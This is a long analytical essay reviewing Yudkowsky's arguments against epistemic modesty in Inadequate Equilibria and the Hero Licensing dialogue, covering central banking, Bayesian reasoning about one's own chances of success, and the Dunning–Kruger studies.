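People who notice an inadequate system often assume they could easily take it over. Yudkowsky calls this the Free Energy Fallacy and illustrates it with an institution that is supposed to cook omelettes but cooks terrible ones. A newcomer with a better recipe will probably still fail, because the people inside are competing fiercely for things that good omelettes don't help anyone win, such as publications or grants.

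### Why able people leave problems unsolved

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the simplest group, decision-makers gain little from deciding well. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, illustrates this with invented scores for how a central banker's reputation might fare. Bankers regard tight money as responsible and creating a lot of money as reckless.

| Policy | The economy booms | The economy collapses |
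|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose tight money gives a 40% chance of a boom, which makes it worth 4 points to the banker. Loose money is worth more only if it gives a better than 70% chance. A banker who knew that loose money would raise the chance of a boom to 65% would therefore still do better personally by keeping money tight.

In other cases somebody knows better but can't prove it. Economists explain this with used cars. A seller knows that her car is in good condition and worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell it from a defective one offers only $8,000. Sellers of good cars withdraw, the remaining cars are worse on average, and buyers offer still less. A doctor who knows that a formula is harming babies has the same problem, because campaigners raising false alarms sound just as urgent. Alexander guesses that of 10,000 affected parents,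 a tenth would look for information and a tenth of those could recognise which warnings were true, leaving a hundred people, too few to get a regulator to act.

The remaining failures are bad Nash equilibria, where nobody can gain by changing alone, although everyone could gain by changing together. Researchers send their best papers to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities judge candidates by those journals because the best papers are in them. A researcher who boycotts the journals hurts her career, and a university that ignores them hires weaker staff, so the journals can charge high fees or refuse to publish repeat experiments without losing their prestige.

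One public-spirited person can often fix a system with a single fault. If researchers care only about citations but funders want to save lives, a researcher willing to go without citations can take on the neglected project. But if funders care only about prestige, that researcher can't get the money, and a lone funder who wants to save lives can't find a researcher. Yudkowsky therefore expects the worst failures where at least two parts of a system are broken, or where one body has sole control.

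Aaronson admires this analysis but doubts that most failures need it. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, he says, about two thirds of the time he eventually reached an "empty skull", a single official who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. A commenter under Alexander's review replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because a competitive market would replace such an official unless something protected him. The two accounts are compatible but require different evidence. To show that an official is obstinate, you have to know something about him beyond his incentives.

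Aaronson also examined his own field, theoretical computer science. It has plenty of well-defined problems that a complete outsider can get credit for solving, and it needs no expensive equipment. Yet he asked why it took outsiders to invent quantum computing and Bitcoin, and whether his colleagues overvalue technical brilliance relative to simple new ideas. A field may be good at solving the problems it recognises but poor at noticing new ones, so calling it "adequate" or "inadequate" is not very informative without specifying the task.

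### The Bank of Japan

Bad incentives can let a mistake last, but they don't show that anyone has made one. Yudkowsky accepts this about the Bank of Japan. Given its governors' incentives, he would not have been surprised to find them either competent or incompetent, so he needed a separate reason to think they were wrong.

He was trying to estimate how fast a fully developed economy grows. He left Japan out and explained in a footnote that its monetary policy was "utterly deranged", by which he meant, roughly, that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, given that Japan had an ageing population, few working women and heavy regulation, and that macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction.

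Yudkowsky got his answer from economists who wrote blogs, especially Scott Sumner, rather than working it out himself. He had watched for a while to see whose short-term predictions came true, and he found Sumner's reasoning convincing as far as he could follow it. Many other economists shared Sumner's position. Ben Bernanke, later head of the American central bank, and Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan, and Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. Yudkowsky compared choosing between existing experts to picking the most likely winner from four long-distance runners, which is far easier than winning the race.

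Less than a month after the exchange with John, the bank changed its policy. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, it set out in 2013 to double the money supply by buying government bonds. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% after inflation. Share prices also jumped on the news, which suggests that investors expected looser money to help. He admits that he picked a favourable example, since governments are most likely to try his preferred policies when prestigious economists already support them.

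One reader of the chapter doubted that the Bank of Japan was a clear case of experts blundering. Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so total output was a misleading measure of the bank's performance. Output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, not much less than America's 2.0%, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

Later evidence is also mixed. In December 2024, the Bank of Japan published a summary of a review of its past policies. According to Kihara and Yamazaki (2024), in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, the bank concluded that the easing since 2013 had some effect on inflation expectations, but not enough to anchor inflation at the 2% target. Kihara reported the bank's explanation that after years of deflation, firms and households deeply believed that wages and prices wouldn't rise much. The bank also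 estimated that the easing had raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, although, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024), it considered the size of such effects uncertain.

In an economy that produces roughly 550 trillion yen a year, a gain of 1.3% to 1.8% is about 7 to 10 trillion yen, or 50 to 100 billion dollars depending on the exchange rate. Over a decade this would come to between half a trillion and a trillion dollars, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of trillions. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimate covers what the bank did after 2013, not what it might have achieved by acting earlier or differently. The policy also had drawbacks. By September 2024 the bank held more than half of all Japanese government bonds, and Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reported complaints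 that it had not properly analysed the side effects.

So Yudkowsky was probably right that creating more money would help, but too confident about how much. The missed inflation target doesn't settle the larger argument, because it would have been predicted both by people who think the bank still did too little and by people who think creating money can't easily change what people expect. Alexander wrote in 2017 that the economy had improved at once and that economists now agreed with the critics. The bank's own findings support the critics much less strongly than he suggested.

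### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, suffered from seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lightbox, hadn't helped her, but spending the northern winter in Chile had. He reasoned that if sunshine worked and a small lamp didn't, she might need more light. He found no report of anyone trying this, so he strung 65 bright LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. The next winter she spent most of her time under fewer lights and did less well, though still better than before.

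This is weak evidence that the treatment works. Brienne knew about the lights and had reason to hope they would help, and people often try something new after an especially bad spell, when they would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Her work, her sleep and the weather may also have differed between winters. The partial relapse under fewer lights supports Yudkowsky's case a little, but she knew about that change too. Yudkowsky himself would be moderately surprised if the method worked reliably, and says only that it is worth trying when other treatments have failed.

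It is even weaker evidence that psychiatry had failed. That would require the treatment to help many patients and researchers to have neglected it. Yudkowsky searched online and later bought a used collection of papers for $6, but he would have put the chance that some researcher had already tested the idea fairly close to even. He could reasonably spend the $600 without settling either question, because another winter in Chile would have cost more.

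The reader who found the book's case-by-case advice fairly obvious raised a better objection, also posted under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*. Yudkowsky explains why a field might overlook a good idea, but someone with an idea that only looks good needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that nobody has adopted it. That also depends on what share of good-looking ideas are good in the first place, which the book doesn't estimate.

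An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a sound field adopts 95% of good ideas, a failing field adopts only 20%, and neither adopts any bad ones. The table gives the chance that an idea is good, given that it looks good and the field hasn't adopted it.

| Share of good-looking ideas that are good | Sound field | Failing field |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 26% |

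If good ideas are rare, an outsider who correctly identifies a failing field will still be wrong about their own idea roughly 98 times in 100. A $600 test would then make sense only if success were worth more than about $37,000. If 30% of good-looking ideas are good, success needs to be worth only about $2,400. The reader added that experiments could be a bad bet for each person who tries one and still be good for society, just as a venture capitalist can profit from a few successes among many failures. People might then run them partly as charity.

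### Finding failure everywhere

Yudkowsky warns that a careless reasoner can find a reason to call any field inadequate. He writes that "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" is not a good rule. Finance has many faults, but you still can't double your money by trading the shares of large American companies. Someone who would see failure in any field learns nothing about a particular field by seeing failure there.

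His remedy is to ask what else would be true if the explanation were right. If hospitals go on using the harmful formula because parents don't really care about newborn babies, as a cynic might say, then few parents should go to much trouble to avoid it. But some drove for hours every month to collect the fish-oil version from Boston, so the cynic's explanation fails. And once poor incentives explain a failure, there is less reason to add stupidity or malice.

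He gives two examples from his own life of misjudging doctors. When a girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and couldn't understand why the emergency staff were so calm. She was having her first migraine. After a dermatologist unsuccessfully treated his dandruff as eczema, he concluded that little could be done. Eight years later he read that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely cured it. He decided that doctors' competence varies so much, compared with what he can find out online, that he has to check each time. One reader thought the dermatologist had done little wrong, since doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that fails.

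Yudkowsky's general advice is to test yourself wherever you will soon learn the answer, to bet on your judgments, and to change your mind sharply after a first success or failure if you have little other experience. He followed this advice when he designed a meal-replacement drink to control his weight. He had good reasons to think existing recipes were poor, but his own didn't work either. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* he also suggests talking to people who have tried to reform a system from inside, and remembering that an opportunity open to someone else may not be open to you.

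In the same chapter he predicts that some readers will use his terms as new excuses, and admits that he has no good, repeatable exercises for teaching the skill. Aaronson found the last third of the book weaker for a related reason. Yudkowsky recounts advice he gave people but leaves out the details of their situations, so readers can't tell when the advice would be good and when it would be terrible. His suggestions are sensible, but they work best on problems like dandruff, where people learn within weeks whether they were right, while someone who judges a research field may wait decades to find out.

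### Missing experts and mistaken experts

Lewis accepts that institutions often have bad incentives, but he distinguishes a surprising absence of expertise from a surprising error by experts. Expertise is absent when hardly anyone has studied an important question. Public health specialists, for example, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine by itself. An outsider may quickly become a leading expert on such a question. Lewis thinks he may be the world's leading authority on how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, because nobody else has really looked into it. He still tries to imagine what a larger group of reasonable people would think of his methods, and lowers his confidence accordingly. He also warns that expertise may be less scarce than it seems, since a few scattered specialists probably do understand nicotine, and matching them could take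 a lot of work.

It is harder to show that experts are wrong, because many people have studied the question and something must have led them away from the truth. Lewis's example is free will. Among philosophers, belief in God strongly predicts incompatibilism, the view that nobody could act freely if earlier causes determined everything. Someone who is confident that God doesn't exist could discount the religious philosophers and lean towards the opposite view. But the other philosophers are far from unanimous, so this doesn't justify great confidence.

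A biased field may also still do better than an outsider. Besides drug companies, Lewis cites psychology before its "replication crisis", when researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. Even then, he argues, true hypotheses were more common in the journals than among all the hypotheses psychologists might have tested. This is a good reply to an outsider who wants to replace the published findings with her own theory, but not to one who only says that many of them are false, since she offers no rival theory and needs much less evidence.

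Lewis called the book's two main examples weak, and they fit his view better than they first appear to. If the light treatment works, it is an example of missing expertise, which he allows for. The Bank of Japan was a single institution that many leading economists had criticised, so a modest person who consulted economists in general, and not just the bank's governors, might also have doubted its policy. Yudkowsky anticipates this and answers that his thesis still holds, because a rich country's central bank could still make a costly mistake that respected economists had explained in print. He is right about that, but the case then shows that institutions may ignore the best experts, not that an outsider can judge better than those experts.

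### How often outsiders are right about failure

The case against modesty needs both of the claims that Lewis identified, that fields fail fairly often and that outsiders can reliably tell which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 fields in 100 are failing, and an outsider recognises 16 of them but also condemns 24 of the 80 sound ones. She is right about only 16 of the 40 fields she condemns. If half of all fields were failing and she judged them with the same accuracy, she would be right about 40 out of 55. If only 20 were failing and she still recognised 16 of them, but condemned just 4 of the 80 sound ones, she would be right about 16 out of 20. Even when she is right that a field is failing, she still has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?"

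Alexander thought the book explained very well how institutions fail, but was disappointed by its attack on the outside view. He gave the example of his father, who used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, a part-ownership of a holiday home. Each time, his family reminded him that people who buy them regret it, and he eventually accepted that he was probably no exception. Yudkowsky had asked to see modest people accomplishing great things. Alexander replied that modesty mostly prevents losses: "Every time my father doesn't buy a time-share, modesty has triumphed." He also thought the book's confidence depended on reaching unusually rational readers, like investment advice in a package marked for delivery only to the billionaire investor Warren Buffett. He thought it probably did reach them, but this doesn't help a reader who is unsure whether they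 are one.

One argument about whether outsiders can identify failing fields concerned decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. People at MIRI believed they had made a major advance in it. Lewis observed that some academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops or seen its work, and that their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that new ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another. The cool reception fits both this explanation and Lewis's, which is that MIRI had gone down a dead end without experts to correct it. Lewis said he was no decision theorist and hadn't examined the arguments himself, so he was relying on how plausible it was that one small community was right and so many fields were wrong.

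Other readers agreed with Yudkowsky that fields often fail but thought he exaggerated how often. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a Bayesian Investor review of his book of the same name, credits him with finding a middle way between excessive respect for institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. But it sides with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on how to judge unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view fails when a situation is truly new, whereas Tetlock's best forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique. An outsider could therefore ask how similar accusations against other fields have turned out before condemning a field.

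Carl Shulman credits Yudkowsky with several striking successes, but thinks he is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often institutions and fields are dysfunctional. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky should look harder for the good reasons that often lie behind an established practice. If experts are divided and one side's arguments convince you, you should find out what the other side knows and whether they claim to have arguments you haven't understood.

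Shulman thinks Yudkowsky did do this for the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the unobserved outcomes described by the theory's equations are as real as what we see. Physicists' arguments about it are public, and its opponents don't claim to have other, more obscure ones. Some rival interpretations are also the same idea under another name, or leave open whether the unobserved outcomes exist, so there is less real disagreement to explain than a count of opinions would suggest. Shulman had seen no comparable effort behind Yudkowsky's views on nutrition or legal precedent.

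## The "Hero Licensing" dialogue: estimating one's own chance of unusual success

An outsider who correctly identifies a failing field still has to estimate her own chance of doing better in it. *Hero Licensing* is mostly an argument about one such estimate. Yudkowsky's younger self, called Eliezer in the dialogue, gives his Harry Potter story a 10% chance of success, and Pat Modesto thinks the figure should be 0.1%. Eliezer is writing the story in his spare time because his main project, a nonfiction book on rationality, is going very slowly. A third character, a masked stranger, is plainly Yudkowsky from 2014, who knows how the story turned out. A fourth, Maude Stevens, joins near the end and also argues for modesty, but she cares about AI rather than fan fiction.

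The stranger says that besides collecting the most reviews, the story has 15 million page views, translations and an audiobook made by fans, and that it has led a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to attend workshops at MIRI.

Eliezer and Pat aren't estimating quite the same thing. Eliezer's 10% covers every outcome he would value at least as much as the stranger's, whereas Pat soon treats it as the chance of writing the single most reviewed story. Eliezer's target is probably easier to hit, so part of the gap between their estimates comes from a misunderstanding, but that could hardly account for a factor of a hundred.

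### Two ways to get a number

Pat starts with the 500,000 stories on the site. He assumes that 90% of them are rubbish and that 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. He likes Eliezer's earlier fiction enough to put him in the top tenth of these, which he thinks gives Eliezer a 1 in 500 chance of being the best. Other sites have fewer stories but better ones, so Pat lowers this to 1 in 1,000 and calls that estimate generous.

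The calculation gives each of the 500 best authors an equal chance. Pat doesn't believe their chances are equal, since he would give Nonjon, one of the most admired authors in the genre, 1 chance in 10, and the novelist Neil Gaiman 2 in 3. He bases these estimates on things anyone can check, such as earlier stories and standing among reviewers. The stranger remarks that Pat's estimates closely follow how respectable each author is. That criticism has less force here because authors in this community earn respect largely by writing popular stories, and Pat is trying to predict popularity.

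Eliezer estimates his chance of success by asking himself which bets he would accept. He would risk $1 to win $20 by betting that the story will succeed, which makes sense if his chance is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. He would start to feel nervous about betting against himself if he had to risk $4 to win $1, which is a good bet only if his chance is below 20%. He then picks a point between these two odds. Their geometric mean is the square root of 20 × 4, or about 9 to 1 against, which is a probability of 10%.

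This turns a feeling into a number without explaining the feeling. Eliezer admits that the figure comes from intuition, but he and the stranger argue that people can train such intuitions on questions whose answers they will soon learn. Eliezer adds that on his last calibration test, he gave ten ranges, each of which he thought 90% likely to contain the right answer, and exactly one missed.

That is weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated person would miss exactly once in 39% of such tests, but someone whose ranges contained the answer only 70% of the time would still miss exactly once in 12% of them. The result therefore favours good calibration by only about three to one. It also doesn't test whether he is calibrated about his own projects, where he has more reason to hope for a particular answer.

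### Looking at the competition

Eliezer thinks the number of rival authors would matter only if he hadn't read their work. He has read the fan fiction with the best reputation, so he can see how strong the competition is. Similarly, once you know how much a parcel weighs, you can predict whether you can lift it without knowing how many things are in it. Pat answers that the number of other authors should still make Eliezer doubt his feeling that he can write something better than any of them has.

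Reading the best stories tells Eliezer more about their quality than counting them would, but he is comparing them with a book he has mostly not written yet, and he may imagine it as better than it will be. Reviews also depend on more than quality. Pat points out that Eliezer can't name any fan-fiction awards, has never asked a leading author about his plot, and is posting on a site that many of the better authors avoid. One reader of the dialogue objected that Yudkowsky dismisses such facts as being about status, although they are directly relevant to predicting popularity within a community.

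The same reader conceded that they would matter less if the reviews came from people who didn't usually read fan fiction. That may well have happened, since Yudkowsky had been blogging for two years and his story became famous among people at Caltech and MIT. Pat's outside view may have failed partly because he chose a poor reference class. He could have chosen a better one, such as other writers who already had a following, without trusting Eliezer's intuition.

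### Multiplying the stages

Pat next asks Eliezer what his success depends on. Eliezer names his enthusiasm, his writing speed, whether the story will be as good as he imagines, whether he will improve as he goes, and how readers will react. Pat gives the first four probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%. Their product is 5%, which is already below Eliezer's estimate of 10% before accounting for readers' reactions. But it is also fifty times Pat's own estimate of 0.1%. To reach that estimate, Pat would have to give the story only a 2% chance of being a triumph with readers even if everything else went right.

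Eliezer objects that the factors aren't independent. An author who stays enthusiastic is more likely to keep writing quickly, so each probability should be conditional on the earlier stages having gone well. If, for illustration, this raises the last three figures to 70%, 40% and 80%, the product is about 18%. He also doesn't need every stage to go well. He might win an audience and then slow down, and in the stranger's account he did slow down, since the story is still unfinished in 2014.

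Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the same mistake in political forecasting. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Some months later Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning, his chance of passing the other two should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had pictured the Trump of August facing the final stages, instead of a candidate who had already won many contests.

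Correcting this for the last two stages raises the estimate only from 2% to just under 5% (four stages at 50%, then a 74% chance of passing the rest). If 2% was badly wrong, Silver must also have been too pessimistic about the early stages, and one surprising result isn't enough to tell how wrong he was.

Yudkowsky makes the more serious point that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make a project look hopeless by dividing it into more stages. If a plan has ten stages and each has a 95% chance of going well, the plan has about a 60% chance of working. A cautious person who gives each stage an 80% chance will give the whole plan about 11%.

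Yudkowsky was most scathing about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, as he had explained in a footnote. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He thinks that listing stages helps people notice what could go wrong, and that businesses use this method to predict fairly well how many people will become customers. But a business can usually measure how many people it loses at each step, whereas Pat has to guess.

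A commenter explained why Kaufman's footnote might not be enough. Kaufman gave freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step. Carrying that thought through some thirty separate guesses is hard. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

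"Fallacy" is a misleading name for the method. Multiplying the chance of each stage, given the stages before it, is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put in. People can also overestimate the chance of success, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If a project has ten independent routes to success and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Someone who gives each route 10% because that seems cautious will get 65%. Eliezer shows that Pat's 5% estimate is unreliable, but this doesn't make his own estimate of 10% more reliable.

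### Reasons that nobody else can check

Pat asks why Eliezer can't explain his reasoning if it is sound. Eliezer says he has private information because he knows what book he is trying to write. The stranger quotes a letter that the economist John Maynard Keynes sent to Bernard Shaw while Keynes was writing the *General Theory*. Keynes wrote that he expected the book to transform economics within about ten years, but that he couldn't expect anyone else to believe this yet.

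Pat replies that people with worthless theories of physics also have reasons they can't explain. Eliezer objects that Pat's standard would reject everybody, including the person who will write the most reviewed story, so not meeting it is no evidence that Eliezer will fail. Pat has a good answer, which is that nobody who buys a lottery ticket can justify expecting to win, not even the winner, and it is still right to give each of them a low chance.

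An author's private conviction is weaker evidence of future success the more unsuccessful authors share it. Suppose one of Pat's 5,000 writes the eventual favourite and is certain to feel as Eliezer does. If 5% of the others, about 250 people, feel the same, each person with the feeling has a 0.4% chance of being that writer. For the chance to be 10%, only nine others could have the feeling. Keynes's letter doesn't help settle how common the feeling is, because people remember it on account of his success, and few collect the letters of economists who expected to revolutionise their field and didn't.

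Eliezer bases his confidence on more than a feeling. He thinks other authors use superficial details, such as knowing many languages, to signal that a character is a genius, and don't make the effort to imagine how such a person would make decisions. He says no rival seriously attempts this. Pat has read a lot of fan fiction and could check that claim. Eliezer could also show Pat a chapter, but early in the dialogue he covers his screen when Pat tries to look at it.

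A reader noticed that Pat also overlooks the fact that Eliezer is already writing quickly and thinks it is going well. This reader would be sceptical of a physicist friend who claimed to be able to solve a famous problem. But if the friend had a solution in mind, was making progress on the details and gave it a 10% chance, the reader would move a long way towards that figure. When someone replied that anybody can say a project is going well, another commenter answered that not everybody does. The second commenter is right, so Pat should raise his estimate somewhat even before he reads any of the work.

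### Fear of failure and feelings about status

Yudkowsky suspects that people find modesty attractive for emotional reasons. One is "anxious underconfidence", a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failing. He once met somebody who liked physics but was training to be a nurse because they were sure they could succeed at nursing. He thinks the main sign of this fear is that people avoid testing a low opinion of themselves, even when the test is as easy as one job interview. He estimates that about 90% of the advice he gives in person on this subject is to be more ambitious.

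The people who ask him for advice may not be typical. One reader of the book thought overconfidence was much more common. If half of all people are 90% sure of something and the other half are 90% sure that it is false, only half of them are right. But a reader of the dialogue realised that he had never estimated the chances that his own creative ideas would succeed, because he hadn't felt allowed to. When he did, he decided that he had been an idiot to neglect them.

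Yudkowsky calls the other motive "status regulation", an impulse to slap down people who claim a higher standing than they have. He thinks most people also require someone to have a certain rank before aiming for a higher one. In the dialogue, Pat is outraged to learn that Eliezer hasn't read all the original Harry Potter books and looks things up on a fan website. The stranger says Pat is reacting to the disrespect, although the unread books matter to the forecast only if not having read them will make the story worse. Yudkowsky says he is describing this emotion from the outside because he doesn't feel it himself.

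Pat and Maude's quarrel is his main illustration. Pat finds it quite believable that Eliezer will make an important contribution to AI alignment, because hardly anyone else is working on it, but doesn't believe he will outdo thousands of fan-fiction authors. Maude finds this ridiculous and argues that experts in machine ethics and many other fields already compete with Eliezer. When that argument fails, she suggests that the people who award research grants have examined alignment and found it unimportant, and then that they are sensibly waiting until AI is more advanced. Eliezer asks where their analyses are, since nobody seems to have published any.

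The stranger says that Pat and Maude are each guarding the hierarchy they care about. Pat knows who ranks where in fan fiction, and Maude feels that saving the world is far too grand a task for somebody like Eliezer. Both therefore invent a world so well run that he couldn't find anything important left undone.

A simpler explanation for much of the quarrel is that Pat counts the people who work directly on each task, while Maude thinks about how difficult the tasks are and who might take them up. They also set different standards for success, since Pat compares making one useful contribution to a small field with coming first in a very large one. Two people who didn't care about status could disagree in the same way. Maude's habit of replacing each failed argument with another is better evidence of a hidden motive, but Yudkowsky wrote her lines.

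Readers suggested other explanations too. One thought that people avoid ambitious projects because failure hurts more than success pleases, and complained that status could explain anything, including a habit of picking fights with experts. Another said that he asks questions like Pat's because helping someone takes a lot of effort, and he wants proof that they have thought through their plan.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask experienced fans to forecast the popularity of several hundred new stories, paying them for accuracy, and show half of the fans a note in which the author predicts great success. If Yudkowsky is right, the forecasts for obscure authors should be too low on average, and the boastful note should lower them further. The same note from an admired author should do little to lower the forecasts. If the fans are simply estimating,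 as Pat says he is, their forecasts for obscure authors should be about right on average.

Even if the experiment confirmed the motive, modesty could still be correct, as Yudkowsky accepts. A doctor who loves contradicting people may still make the right diagnosis. People also have obvious motives for rejecting modesty, since most would enjoy finding out that they know better than the experts.

### How much the book's success proves

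Pat agrees that if the story succeeded, he would reconsider his method rather than just insist that a thousand-to-one chance had come up. He would be right to, because success is a hundred times likelier if the chance was Eliezer's 10% than if it was Pat's 0.1%. If those are the only two options, someone who first thought Pat's figure nine times as plausible as Eliezer's should end up 92% confident in Eliezer's.

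This assumes that the story was Yudkowsky's only attempt at something so ambitious. "Hero Licensing" mentions at least one other, a nonfiction book that he hoped might become a bestseller. The table shows how the evidence changes if he had one success among several comparable projects, each with the same chance of succeeding. The totals of 20 and 50 are illustrative, not counts of his actual attempts.

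| Projects, with exactly one success | Likelihood if each has a 10% chance | Likelihood if each has a 0.1% chance | Which figure the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10%, by 100 to 1 |
| 20 | 27% | 2% | 10%, by about 14 to 1 |
| 50 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.1%, by about 1.7 to 1 |

If only one of 20 projects succeeded, a person who began with odds of nine to one in Pat's favour would end up only about 60% confident in Eliezer's figure. Nobody can judge how impressive the one success is without knowing how many projects failed.

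A similar problem arises with other authors. If 1,000 people each give themselves a 10% chance when they really have 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and everyone will hear about the success and not the failures. Eliezer anticipates something like this when he says that Pat, who heard the prediction beforehand, would have better evidence than a stranger who came across Eliezer later because of the story.

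But nobody heard this prediction beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote both parts after the story had succeeded, and the stranger says that Eliezer would never have thought of the question in those terms in 2010. The 10% is therefore Yudkowsky's reconstruction of what he would have said, made when he already knew the outcome. It may well be accurate, but he can't claim credit for it as a forecast. He also invented Pat's 0.1%, so the dialogue doesn't show that a real expert on fan fiction would have been so pessimistic. The story's success is good evidence that Yudkowsky's chance was much better than one in a thousand, but much weaker evidence that he could have known this beforehand.

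One reader asked whether Pat was even badly calibrated, and he might not be. If he gives 1,000 hopeful authors a 0.1% chance each and one succeeds, his forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying that author. Eliezer's complaint is that Pat can't tell who will succeed. To show that he does better than Pat, Eliezer would need to make many such estimates in advance, including low ones for projects that then failed.

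### A licence to try

Eliezer needs much less evidence to justify writing the story. To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that the whole book would take 1,000 hours, but he can post the opening chapters after 20 hours and see how readers respond. He finishes the book only if the response is promising. A story that would triumph always gets a promising response, and so do 2% of the others. The table shows how many hours of his time a triumph would have to be worth to justify the effort, ignoring any smaller benefits.

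| Chance of a triumph | If he commits to the whole book | If he tries the opening first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 hours | About 41,000 hours |

By Pat's estimate, a triumph would have to be worth 500 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, to justify the project if Eliezer had to commit himself at the start, but only about 20 years if he could test the opening first. He also finds the writing easy and wants to learn why it goes so fast, so even Pat could reasonably tell him to post a few chapters. Eliezer says he will give up if the story doesn't work the first time.

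None of this makes 10% a better estimate than 0.1%. A large benefit can justify an attempt that will probably fail, but it doesn't make success more likely. Eliezer also refuses to justify tiny chances by the size of the benefit. When Pat asks whether he will claim that the story is worth writing even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, he answers that he never says such things.

Yudkowsky is impatient with Pat largely because Pat's questions distract him from his work. He compares them to asking a juggler, in the middle of her act, whether she only thinks she can catch. Defending his choices to critics also makes them harder to abandon later. This is sensible advice for somebody at work, but the juggler can still ask the question before she pays to travel to an audition. As one reader suggested, people can ignore the outside view while working and consult it at other times.

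Other people's interests also matter. A reader argued that nobody has the authority to forbid an attempt that might fail, as long as the person isn't conning anyone out of resources. Another replied that investors and donors are entitled to ask why they should expect success. A third pointed out that medicine and law require actual licences because incompetent people can do harm. The retired engineer may study minimum wages as long as she likes, but if she asks a foundation to fund her instead of an economist, its staff need some reason to think she will do better.

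Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that most people seem to need about a 70% chance of success to keep working through the hard parts of a project, and asked how to motivate them without charisma or false beliefs. One reader passed on a trick from managers at technology companies, who break a risky project into smaller goals that are useful in themselves and almost certainly achievable. This lets people persist without exaggerating the odds of the larger goal.

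The dialogue gave its readers a name for their own self-doubt. One said he read it because people kept telling him to stop listening to the Pat Modesto in his head. This advice may help someone who is too timid, but friends could give it just as easily to someone whose plan is bad. Eliezer finds the same weakness in Pat's warning that "being wrong feels just like being right."

*My Most Costly Delusion* (March 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a different kind of licence. Its author used to leave the most urgent problems to more competent people, but now thinks there are too few of them for that. Running into a burning house is foolish when good firefighters are three minutes away, but the author thinks the calculation changes if the nearest crew is three hours away, drunk and unfit. An amateur should therefore act, even with no claim to special talent. This avoids the dispute over 10% and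 0.1%, since the author admits incompetence.

Commenters replied that the absence of firefighters doesn't make an untrained person more likely to survive the fire, and that the most likely result is one more death. A hungry child with nobody to help him may reasonably try to catch birds, but desperation won't make him better at trading shares. The post offers a partial answer: where few people are working on a problem, a newcomer can become useful after learning relatively little. This claim concerns how much an additional worker contributes, and it can be true whether or not the newcomer is right about anything the field's members dispute.

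## How well people judge their own exceptional ability

The author who gives himself a 10% chance of a triumph and the engineer who thinks she reasons better than economists are both estimating how they rank against other people. Their critics often bring up the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least able people overrate themselves most because they can't see their own mistakes. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Eliezer complain that people use the effect as a trap, putting you in a group that usually fails and then treating your reasons for confidence as more evidence that you belong in it.

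### The 1999 studies

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates and asked them to guess how they ranked against other students. In the first study, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with professional comedians' ratings. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Three more studies used questions with definite right answers.

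| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: guess | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| 20 grammar questions | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| 10 logic puzzles about cards | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The worst students also misjudged their raw scores. In the card study, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 puzzles but had solved 0.3.

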